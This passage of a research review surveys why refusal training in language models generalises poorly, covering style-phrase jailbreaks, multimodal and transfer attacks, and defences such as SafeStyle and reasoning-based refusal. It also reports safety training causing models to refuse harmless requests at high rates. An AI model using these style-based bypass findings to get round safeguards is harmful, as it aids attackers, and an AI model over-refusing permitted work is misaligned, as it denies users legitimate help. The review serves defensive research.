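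Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open-weight models and found that moral understanding and refusal form at different times. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those lists. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers also release earlier versions, the directions for moral content were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The direction that controls refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, where 1 would mean the same direction. Removing this direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's score on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75).

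A further experiment swapped parts of the model's internal state between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusals soon levelled off at about the effect of swapping a single direction for "harm". Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal, and a rewrite might weaken that signal without changing how the model represents the request's purpose. The claim about rewrites is an inference, because the experiment didn't use jailbreaks. The experiment also covered only OLMo-3. In a smaller comparison, refusals in Llama-3.1-8B did depend on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

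More varied safety data might not be enough if safe behaviour is harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) tested this by training models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. In a navigation task for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, the training error was 0.1 for both teachers. The two training errors were also close in a customer-records task for a language model. On new tasks, however, the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate in both settings, so a low training error did not show that the safe behaviour would carry over.

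*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found better transfer. It trained language-model agents on tasks where breaking the rules was profitable, and gave some of them safety training as well. The test then changed the names, documents and tools in the scenario but kept the same rules about what the agent was allowed to do. The safety training still reduced profitable violations, and the effect carried over to equivalent wordings of the rules and to a new kind of limit, set per account instead of overall. When the rules allowed more, the agents used the extra permission, so they had not simply become more cautious. These tasks did not involve refusing harmful requests. The result still shows that safety training can carry over when an instruction is reworded but means the same thing, so the mismatch is a common outcome of training but not an inevitable one.

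### The same request with and without a style

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary style phrases matter. Many requests consist of a style phrase, such as "create a list of", and a core intent, such as "healthy snacks". Harmful requests in standard jailbreak benchmarks have the same structure, even before anyone applies an attack to them.

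Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the intent from each harmful request in seven benchmarks, keeping only words from the original. They checked the results with a second model and checked 100 by hand. They dropped the requests that had no style phrase to remove, about 4% of the total. They gave the remaining 2,134 requests, each with and without its style phrase, to 36 language models from seven families.

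Attack success was higher with the style phrase in 32 of the 36 models. The effect appeared on all seven benchmarks, and on two of them it appeared in 34 models. Mistral's models had the largest increases, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models had small increases or decreases. Two safety classifiers, used as alternative judges, mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which replies were harmful.

One objection is that removing the style phrase also removes the request. A model given only a noun phrase may reply with a definition or a question, which counts as a failed attack. A smaller experiment, in which Xiao and colleagues added each of six styles to each of 50 harmful intents, partly answers this objection.

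| Added style | Average rise in attack success | Models with a rise (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| List | 1.5 points | not given |
| Code | 3.5 points | 20 |
| Legal document | 5.1 points | 16 |
| Poem | 10.2 points | 19 |
| News story | 13.4 points | 23 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 points | 31 |

All six styles turn the noun phrase into a request, but the largest rise is about 19 times the smallest, so the added request probably isn't the whole explanation. The list style adds a clear request and has almost no effect on average, which suggests that most of the rise for the other styles comes from the style itself.

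Xiao and colleagues found no significant relation between the rise in attack success against a model and either its size or its release date. The result for size is a weak test of the mismatch account, which might seem to predict that larger models are more vulnerable because they understand more. Even the smallest models in the experiment can understand a request for a list or a news story. The newest date from early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

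### Attention and familiar phrases

Xiao and colleagues then investigated why some models were more affected than others. Language models use attention, a mechanism that gives each word of the prompt a weight when the model computes its next internal state. For each model except GPT-4o-mini, they averaged the weights on the style words and subtracted the average weight on the words expressing the harmful intent. Models that gave relatively more attention to style tended to have larger rises in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.456. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

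A correlation of 0.456 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. It may also partly reflect differences between developers. Mistral's models generally scored high on both measures and Google's Gemma models scored low on both, so another difference between Mistral's and Google's training could produce the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

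The OLMo models' instruction data (the examples that teach a model to follow requests) are public, so Xiao and colleagues could count how often pairs of adjacent words from each style phrase occurred there. Phrases that raised attack success were significantly more common in the data than phrases that didn't, which suggests that style doesn't work only by being unfamiliar. The model had presumably seen the successful phrases almost always in harmless requests, so it may have learned to treat them as a sign that a request is harmless.

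### Fine-tuning on one style

To test whether familiarity with a style causes the failures, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model a little further) on 1,000 harmless instructions with good answers. They trained different versions of the model on the same instructions written as requests for lists, as requests for poems, in their original mixture of styles, or partly with no style. They then tested each version on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

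All the fine-tuned models became easier to attack, even though the training examples contained nothing harmful. Attack success rose most when the harmful request had the same style as the training examples. Training on lists caused the largest overall increase and also raised attack success in other styles, while training on the original mixture of styles caused the smallest. Replacing some of the styled instructions with unstyled ones greatly reduced the increase. It made little difference whether the style phrase came at the beginning or the end.

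Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model had learned to respond to the list style or only to the particular words used in training. Attack success still rose significantly when harmful requests asked for a list in different words. It rose considerably less when requests shared wording with the training phrase but did not ask for a list, so the model had mostly learned the style.

This experiment is better evidence than the attention correlation because the versions differed only in their training data. It also changes the mismatch account somewhat. Refusal training may leave a style uncovered, and ordinary helpfulness training can then widen the gap by pairing that style with harmless requests thousands of times. An augmentation that adds variety only to the harmless half of the data could widen it too.

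### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeStyle, which adds a few refusals in the same style as the fine-tuning data. In their main experiments, each fine-tuning set contained 10,000 harmless instructions in one style and 50 safety examples. They compared SafeStyle with five existing defences and with undefended fine-tuning, on three models and six styles.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the percentage-point change in attack success caused by fine-tuning, measured on harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning data. "Ordinary safety examples" are refusals in their original, varied styles.

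| Style | No defence | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples removed most of the damage in most styles, but far from all of it for poems. With SafeStyle, models ended up slightly or considerably safer in every style than before the fine-tuning. Across all the models and data sets, its average safety rank was 1.04 out of seven, where 1 is best, and the next-best method averaged 3.33. SafeStyle reduced usefulness only slightly. It ranked 3.8 on average for the quality of answers to harmless requests, compared with 3.4 for ordinary safety examples.

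The model could already refuse harmful requests, so the 50 safety examples probably only had to break the association between the style and harmless requests, not teach the model what is harmful. This would explain how so few examples could offset 10,000 others. Similarly, networks trained on damaged images needed only a very small share of relevant examples to cope with impulse noise. Adding more safety examples lowered attack success further but began to reduce the quality of the styled answers.

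SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary safety examples was much smaller on two real collections of instructions, which contain many styles. Fine-tuning on one of them, Dolly-15K, raised attack success on Llama by 41.6 points with no defence, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Matching the style therefore matters mostly when the fine-tuning data are uniform in style, as they might be for a company that adapts a model to write legal documents.

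Xiao and colleagues also tested styles that were absent from the fine-tuning data. After training on legal documents, attack success averaged over six styles rose by 56.3 points with no defence and fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle. Ordinary safety examples did almost as well, with a fall of 0.9 points, so little of this protection seems specific to SafeStyle. The six styles also include legal documents, so the average doesn't measure unfamiliar styles alone.

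SafeStyle thus repairs a weakness that the developer's own fine-tuning creates, and the developer already knows which style is involved. Xiao and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it. They also didn't report whether it makes the model refuse more harmless requests, which a score for the quality of ordinary answers could easily miss.

### Unusual images and uncertainty

Research published in 2025 found that blended and otherwise unusual images can make multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, refuse less often. One possible explanation is that a model may not refuse when it can't tell what a picture shows, because it isn't confident enough that the request is harmful. This fits what happens in mixup, where image classifiers trained on blended images become less confident as a blend approaches half and half.

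However, uncertainty doesn't by itself make a model answer, since a cautious model could refuse whenever it was unsure. For uncertainty to lower refusals, the model must answer by default and refuse only when the signs of harm are strong enough. Uncertainty about the content should also make the answers worse, so most of the requests the model stops refusing might get vague or mistaken replies that are no use to an attacker.

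Xiao and colleagues' text experiments weakly support the idea. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible outputs. The benchmark with the most blatant requests had the lowest average entropy, 0.880, and attacks on it succeeded only 3% of the time. The benchmark with the highest average entropy, 1.105, contains ambiguous medical scenarios, and style phrases raised attack success on it in 34 of 36 models. But the two benchmarks differ in much more than uncertainty. For example, reasonable people might disagree about whether some of the medical requests are harmful.

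Another explanation is that refusals in these models depend mainly on text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, the most common kind of multimodal model, on harmful and harmless text paired with various images. When the text was plainly harmful, half of the models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever the image. When the text was harmless and the image harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Some of the answers they gave may have been appropriate, because a harmless question about a disturbing picture can be fine to answer. Pictures of harmful text drew more refusals (10% to 60%), presumably because the model could read the words and treat them like a typed request.

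The results for one of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are particularly hard to explain by uncertainty about the content. It refused 90.7% of harmful text requests without an image but only 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. The request was still in plain text, so the image didn't make it harder to read. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, its response mentioned the image first, which suggests that the image changed how the model framed the request.

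*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that safeguards built for text are not enough, because images can carry harmful content past them. One defence it describes sends the visual input through a text-only route, where the model's safety training still applies. If this restores a refusal, the model must have been able to recognise the content, which would be evidence against uncertainty as the reason it did not refuse the image.

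A direct test would measure the model's uncertainty about what each blended or unusual image shows, and whether the model can describe the content correctly when asked separately. It would also compare images that are strange but easy to recognise with images that look ordinary but are hard to make out. If uncertainty is the cause, refusals should fall for the images that are hard to make out but not for the strange ones. The test would also need to check that the replies were harmful and responded to the real content of the image. Without such a test, uncertainty is only one of several plausible explanations, and adding blended images to the safety data could work for unrelated reasons.

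### One failure is enough

Even if refusal training covered every style to some extent, it would still aim at the wrong quantity. Augmented training minimises the average loss over the transformations $g$ that the developer has chosen, whereas an attacker looks for the transformation with the highest loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[L(\theta, gx)\big] \;\le\; \max_g L(\theta, gx).$$

In the six-style experiment, attack success rose by an average of 10.4 points across the styles, but an attacker who knew the results would choose Shakespearean English and gain 28.7 points. Adversarial training directly reduces the worst case, but only over small changes to each pixel of an image. Nobody has a comparably simple way to define all the rewrites that keep a request's meaning, let alone search them.

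Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. An evaluator could also miss the problem, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures on 300 independent test prompts.

Lowering the average still helps. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of a success in 100 independent attempts is only about 10%.

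Real attempts aren't independent, though, because their outcomes share causes. Some requests are so blatant that a model almost never answers them in any form, and some styles work poorly for a large class of requests. Xiao and colleagues' results varied by benchmark, style and model. The table uses an invented example to show how much this matters. In each row, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, and the attacker makes 100 attempts at each request.

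| What decides the outcome | Requests answered at least once |
|---|---|
| Chance alone | 63% |
| The request: 1 in 100 is always answered, the rest never | 1% |
| The style: 1 in 100 always works, and the attacker tries each once | 100% |

In the second row, repeating an attempt doesn't help, because a request that fails once will always fail. In the third row, success is certain, and the attacker learns which style works and can use it immediately next time. Attackers do better than the independence formula implies if they learn from failures, and worse if the model refuses some requests every time or the operator blocks suspicious accounts. The 63% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. To estimate the risk, an evaluator has to try the same requests repeatedly and report the share that ever get a harmful answer.

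The third row is also the usual result of augmentation with a fixed list of styles, which removes most of the weak styles but leaves one or two that the developer didn't think of.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker often can't see inside the target model and has to prepare the attack on another model, called a surrogate. In image classification, the attacker computes a small change to an image that makes the surrogate misclassify it, and hopes that the change also works on the target. A change computed for only one network often depends on that network's peculiarities, so it fails on others. This is overfitting, the same problem that makes a classifier do well on its training images and badly on new ones.

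Augmentation helps in both cases. Just as a developer trains on altered copies, an attacker can look for a change that works on average across altered copies of the picture, so that it doesn't depend on accidental details of the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a family of such methods shares the aim of preventing overfitting to the surrogate. How much any particular method helps is less certain. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions and found that some didn't beat established baselines, so earlier comparisons may have been unfair.

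The training of the surrogate matters too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied how augmentation affects it (this is a different group from those behind the mixup papers). At any picture, the gradient of a network's loss is the direction in which a small change does the most damage. If two networks have similar gradients, a change that harms one is likely to harm the other. For a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$ with losses $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

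$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|}.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with this similarity and with the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how little its gradient changes between nearby inputs. They then measured the similarity between networks of two designs, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways.

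| Surrogate's training | Ordinary target | CutMix target | Mixup target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.160 |

Training either network in a pair with mixup or CutMix made their gradients much less similar, unless both were trained with the same augmentation. Two networks trained with mixup had the most similar gradients of any pair. Cutout, which keeps the original label, had a much weaker effect, so the mixed labels probably matter more than the altered images.

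Attacks transferred less well when the surrogate, the network used to compute them, had been trained with mixup or CutMix. In one comparison, changes computed on an ordinary network fooled a second ordinary network 80% of the time. The rate was 31% when the surrogate had trained with mixup on nine-tenths of its examples, and 20% with CutMix.

Training the target with mixup, so that ordinary surrogates no longer match it, is not a complete defence. In another test, attacks from an ordinary surrogate still fooled a mixup-trained target 69% of the time. Attacks from a mixup-trained surrogate fooled the same kind of target only 54% of the time, although its gradients were more similar to the target's, so similarity isn't the only factor. On CIFAR-10, mixup and CutMix also tended to make the networks less smooth, which made them poorer surrogates.

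These experiments concern small, computed changes to pixels, whereas a person who asks for an answer in verse doesn't use gradients. But an attack that survives many variations probably exploits something that different models have in common, and this part of the explanation may carry over to chat models. Shakespearean English raised attack success in 31 of the 36 models that Xiao and colleagues tested, though nobody had tailored the style to any of them. If developers train on similar collections of instructions, their models may be vulnerable to the same styles, so a weakness found in one model is worth testing for in the others.

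## Experiments that add transformed requests to refusal training

If a chat model fails to refuse harmful requests in some style because its safety data lacked that style, the obvious fix is to add refusals of such requests. SafeStyle did this for styles the developer already knew about. But an attacker can choose a different style, so the gain on held-out transformations matters more than the gain on known ones.

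### More attack styles

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built a dataset called Egida by collecting 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics and rewriting them in 20 attack styles. The test set contains only topics and styles that are absent from the training set.

The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which gives it a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely. The bad replies were the model's own unsafe answers, so every training example corrected a mistake it had made. The good replies came from two unrelated models.

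Attack success on the held-out topics and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points across four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smallest Qwen model, which improved steadily with more data. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

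Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then varied the number of attack styles in the training data from 1 to 12 and the number of topics from 1 to 6. More variety helped in some cases but had no significant effect overall, while more examples helped more reliably. This is surprising because in the image experiments, the more varied augmentations kept more of their gains on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

Several things may explain this result. The models had already had safety training, so the new training may have mostly reinforced what they had learned. The split also separates styles by name, so similar attacks can appear in both sets. Two variants of one attack family are in the training set, and a third is in the test set. Finally, the judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on about 78% of replies. The raters agreed with each other on only 75%, so the judge was about as good as a person,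 but that much disagreement could hide a modest effect of variety.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) also found little benefit from more varied training data. It tested a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much weight each part of the prompt gets. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.6% when two families of jailbreak were added. The rate of wrongful refusals was about 10% in both cases. This method changes much less of the model than ordinary refusal training does, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

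How training attacks are generated may matter more than their variety. *CHASE* (2026) trained a defender against an attacker model that learned to rewrite requests by trial and error, without starting from templates. This made the defender robust to a wider range of attacks than training against fixed templates did, including attacks from other families. The proposed explanation is that the attacker had to discover the basic framings that many known jailbreaks share.

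Training on more refusals can also make a model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes fine-tuning three open models on about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts, with refusals copied from OpenAI's o1-mini. After the training, jailbreaks from a separate multilingual test succeeded more often against all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The effect on languages absent from the training data varied by model.

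### Distance from the training examples

The number of styles is a crude measure of variety, because the model may represent two styles almost identically or requests within one style very differently. A more direct measure is the distance from a new prompt to the nearest training prompt in the model's internal representation.

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, built a theory on this idea and then tested its main assumption. In the theory, an evaluator looks for jailbreaks and a trainer fine-tunes the model on each one found. If $D$ is the set of prompts the model has trained on, the model refuses everything within some distance $\varepsilon$ of them:

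$$V_\varepsilon(D) = \bigcup_{s \in D} B(s, \varepsilon),$$

where $B(s,\varepsilon)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the prompt $s$. Both players make new prompts by transforming old ones. The evaluator succeeds with any prompt outside $V_\varepsilon(D)$.

The simplest version puts the prompts on a circle of circumference 1. Suppose the evaluator has five prompts, spaced a fifth of the circle apart, and tries one per round. The trainer can add copies of known prompts, shifted by a third of the circle. A copy of the prompt at 0 lands at 1/3, while the nearest of the evaluator's prompts is at 2/5, which is 1/15 further on. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 1/15, the copy covers nothing new, and the evaluator succeeds in all five rounds. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, each copy can cover a prompt that the evaluator hasn't used yet, and the trainer finishes sooner. With $p$ evaluator prompts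 and trainer shifts of $1/q$, the threshold is

$$\varepsilon^\star = \frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}.$$

The formula shows how a trainer can add many transformed copies and gain nothing if none of them is close enough to what the attacker tries next. It can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave, because real prompts don't lie on a circle.

Wang and colleagues tested whether refusals spread only locally. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts that had many close neighbours in a collection of more than 80,000. They then tried 2,999 other jailbreak prompts at various distances from the 47, sampling ten replies to each. In all three models, the refusal rate depended strongly on distance, and the training carried over mainly to nearby prompts. General knowledge barely changed, and the models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests,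 so the training hadn't made them refuse everything. However, these were plain harmless requests, which are the easiest to answer.

Wang (2026) asked in a seminar talk on the work, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, whether such fine-tuning gives general robustness. It did not with 47 prompts and a very small adjustment to the model. Egida's training sets contained thousands of examples, which would cover much more of the space even if each example had only a local effect. That might also explain why the number of examples mattered more in Egida than the number of named styles.

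Wang and colleagues also tested whether rewrites can be treated as movements in this space. For 13 transformations, they predicted the rewritten prompt's representation by scaling the original's and adding a fixed shift. This explained 81% to 90% of the variation, so a given rewrite moves different prompts in much the same way. A developer might therefore be able to estimate in advance whether a new transformation lies far from the training data.

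### Reasoning instead of a stock refusal

The experiments described so far changed the prompts, but Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) changed the replies in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*. They argue that a stock refusal is too easy to learn because the model can produce it by matching surface features of plainly worded harmful requests. Those features are missing when the request comes in another form.

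The evidence that the model has the knowledge it needs comes from sampling several replies to the same attack and scoring the safest one. A refusal-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed on 92% of persuasively framed requests when it gave one reply, but on 64% when the safest of eight replies was scored. With 128 replies, attack success on four held-out transformations fell by an average of 60%.

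This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the model refused at random 4% or 5% of the time, choosing the safest of eight replies would produce about the same fall from 92% to 64%. A better test would also sample replies to harmless requests in the same form and check whether refusals were rarer. The model's internal representations give some independent support for the shortcut explanation, since plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but transformed harmful requests were mixed in with the harmless ones.

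The remedy is to train the model to reason before it replies. GPT-4o first writes replies to harmful requests, following guidelines to consider the request in steps, reflect on its reasoning, give that reasoning a safety score from 0 to 1, and base the final reply on the score. Other models then discard any reply that doesn't follow the guidelines or doesn't refuse. The training prompts leave out the guidelines, so the model learns to reason this way without instructions, and users see only the final reply.

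The table shows attack success for the 8-billion-parameter model with either 800 or 5,000 harmful requests in its training data. Those requests were all plainly worded, so only the first row resembles the training data. The other four rows are for transformations the model did not see in training.

| Test requests | Stock refusals, 800 | Stock refusals, 5,000 | Reasoning, 800 | Reasoning, 5,000 |
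|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Role-play prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Cipher-style prompts | 50% | 58% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 66% | 50% | 19% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 84% | 92% | 72% | 44% |

With stock refusals, more data made the model safer on plain requests but less safe on three of the four transformations. A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen only the improvement. Harmful requests made up 14% of the larger training set, against 24% of the smaller one, because the number of ordinary helpful examples grew faster. The lower share may have contributed to the worse results.

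With reasoning, attack success was lower in every row. But in a separate run on the small training set, a model that learned to reason without reflection and scoring still failed on 30% of role-play prompts, about as many as with stock refusals. In one example, it noted that a request was harmful and then answered it. Adding reflection cut the failure rate to 11%, and requiring the model to act on its own score cut it to 4.5%.

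An automated attacker that revises its prompts was much harder to stop. The 70-billion-parameter model failed on 94% of requests when trained on stock refusals and on 58% when trained to reason. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about roles to the prompt. This cut failures to 4% for the model trained to reason, but only to 84% for the one trained on stock refusals. However, they wrote the guideline after reading the attacks it was meant to stop, so other attacks may need different guidelines.

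Two older defences, which train the model's internal representations directly, failed on only 2% and 4% of persuasive requests, against 26% for guideline reasoning on the same base model. Wang and colleagues think the methods could be combined. They also report that guideline reasoning did not reduce average performance on coding, mathematics and tool use, but those tasks do not measure whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful.

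### Pictures and sound

For a model that accepts images and audio, changing the type of input is another transformation. The same harmful request can be typed, shown as words in a picture or spoken.

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 such versions. They asked each model to describe what it perceived in an input, and excluded the inputs it didn't understand. This avoids a problem with ordinary attack success rates, which make a model look safe when it has only failed to understand the input. All eleven models had their lowest average safety scores on inputs that combined sound, visuals and text.

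They then gave one of the less safe models, MiniCPM-o-2.6, extra safety training on four existing data sets, one at a time. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful reply to the inputs it understood.

| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
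| Text (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| Image and text (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| Image and text (SPA-VL) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Pan and colleagues describe a "diagonal effect", in which training helps most on the type of input it used and less on other types. They measure the benefit as the share of the gap to a perfect safety score that the training closes. Training on VLGuard closed 69% of the gap for images with text, 57% for audio with text and 51% for all three together. Training on HH-Harmless closed 48% for text and 25% for images with text.

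The pattern depends partly on the measure. In percentage points, HH-Harmless reduced harmful replies by about 10 on text and by more than 20 on each of the other types, where there was more room to improve. The two image-and-text sets made replies to text about as safe as the better text set did, and they helped a great deal with audio, though they contained none. Safety training therefore transferred substantially between input types, but even after the best training, the model gave harmful replies to a fifth of the inputs that combined all three types, and these inputs contained no deliberate jailbreaks.

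Pan and colleagues next augmented the training data by converting HH-Harmless and VLGuard into each of four input types, and trained a separate model on each version. Models did slightly better when trained on the input type they were tested on than when trained on the original data. The gain was smallest for requests that combined image, audio and text. The researchers conclude that harmful requests of this type are inherently harder, so the same number of matching examples achieves less. Each model trained on only one version, so the experiment didn't test the usual form of augmentation, in which a model sees the same request in all four types.

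### A bias toward answering

Training on images with text may help with audio because the model already recognises the harm and has only learned to answer whenever something other than text is present. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about images. The data that teach a language model to discuss pictures contain almost no refusals, so the model may learn to always answer questions about pictures.

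Replacing VLGuard's harmful pictures with unrelated harmless ones, removing the reasons given for refusals, or removing the harmless questions included for contrast made little difference to safety in nearly every case. The main exception was one model trained with the replacement pictures, which failed on 38% of attacks that put the request inside an image.

They then took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced every answer with a refusal, and mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples. Nothing in this training set was harmful. The table gives results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images.

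| Measure | Before | VLGuard | Refusals to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful pictures with keywords | 96.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Attack success, request written in the image | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Harmful text requests refused | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82% |
| Harmless text requests answered | 92% | 77.2% | 90.4% |
| Harmless image questions answered | 100% | 99% | 88.4% |

The model refused nearly all the harmful image requests and relatively few of the harmless ones, which strongly suggests that it could already tell them apart. If it had just learned to refuse at random, it would have refused about 29% of each, the share of refusals in the training data. However, the success measure is based on stock refusal phrases, so a reply that opens with an apology and then helps anyway could count as a refusal.

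The share of refusals in the training data seems to matter more than their number. About 13,000 refusals made up 2% of the much larger data set used to teach the model about images. They reduced attack success on harmful pictures only to 59%, and attacks with the request written in the image still worked more than 99% of the time. Raising the share to 5% did not improve the results. Timing may matter too, since the more successful experiment added refusals at the end of training, so no later examples could undo their effect.

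Correcting the bias helped less with harmful text requests, where the model learned something more from the curated data. The correction also made the model refuse more than a tenth of the harmless questions in one image collection, probably because many of the medical questions had asked the model to describe pictures.

No published study appears to have used mixup or CutMix images to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The closest work, *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), presents 4,000 training examples with two separate images that are harmful only in combination. For example, a camera and a bedroom together suggest illegal surveillance. The model must reason about how the images relate, but each one is easy to recognise.

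Blended pictures might need a different kind of training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies refusal training only to the language part of the model, leaving the image-processing part unchanged. If that part processes blended pictures poorly, this training could make the model more cautious about unclear pictures, but it couldn't improve the image processing itself. Nobody has measured how many harmless collages and double exposures a model trained this way would refuse.

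### Why safety data cause wrongful refusals

Nearly every defence makes models wrongly refuse more harmless requests. In the Egida experiments, the largest Llama model became the safest of the four, but with nearly 4,000 training examples it also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expanded the training set to 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of such requests, and up to 70% of an especially hard subset, while the largest Qwen model stayed stable.

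*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A harmful training request consists mostly of harmless material. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains a polite request for help and the idea of making a video. Training attaches the refusal to the whole request, so the harmless parts become what the paper calls refusal triggers.

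To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep the rest. They then rewrote the results to be progressively less like the originals. One of their models rarely refused requests before refusal training, and it refused 3.6% of these harmless ones. After refusal training with ordinary harmless examples mixed in, it refused 71% of those closest to the training requests and 45% of those furthest away. This resembles the distance effect in *The Evaluation Game*, except that here the refusals spread to harmless requests.

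As a remedy, Xue and colleagues trained on the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| Requests | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmless requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
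| Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Attack success, SorryBench | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

These examples reduced wrongful refusals much more than Alpaca did, although there were far fewer of them, because they covered the region where the wrongful refusals occurred. But wrongful refusals stayed well above their starting level, and attacks succeeded somewhat more often than with Alpaca. Less closely matched examples led to more wrongful refusals and fewer successful attacks. Replacing the closest rewrites with the most distant ones raised refusals of general requests from 21% to 60% and lowered attack success on SorryBench from 8% to 4%.

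The same thing can happen with transformations. *CHASE* found that its defender's wrongful refusals were concentrated on fiction, role-play and games, the framings that many jailbreaks use. If a developer adds harmful requests written as stories but no harmless stories, the model can easily lower its training loss by refusing stories. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend against mixing safe requests into preference training. Their advice may suit their method, but following it removes the examples that would show the model which requests it should not refuse.

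The most direct approach pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that differs mainly in intent. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried this on political persuasion with the Qwen3-8B model. They wanted the model to refuse propaganda and targeted manipulation but answer factual political questions. Training only on refusals raised the model's refusal rate on harmful political requests from 9% to 85% and nearly eliminated unsafe replies on three general safety tests. But it also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound harmful but aren't, from 2% to 74%.

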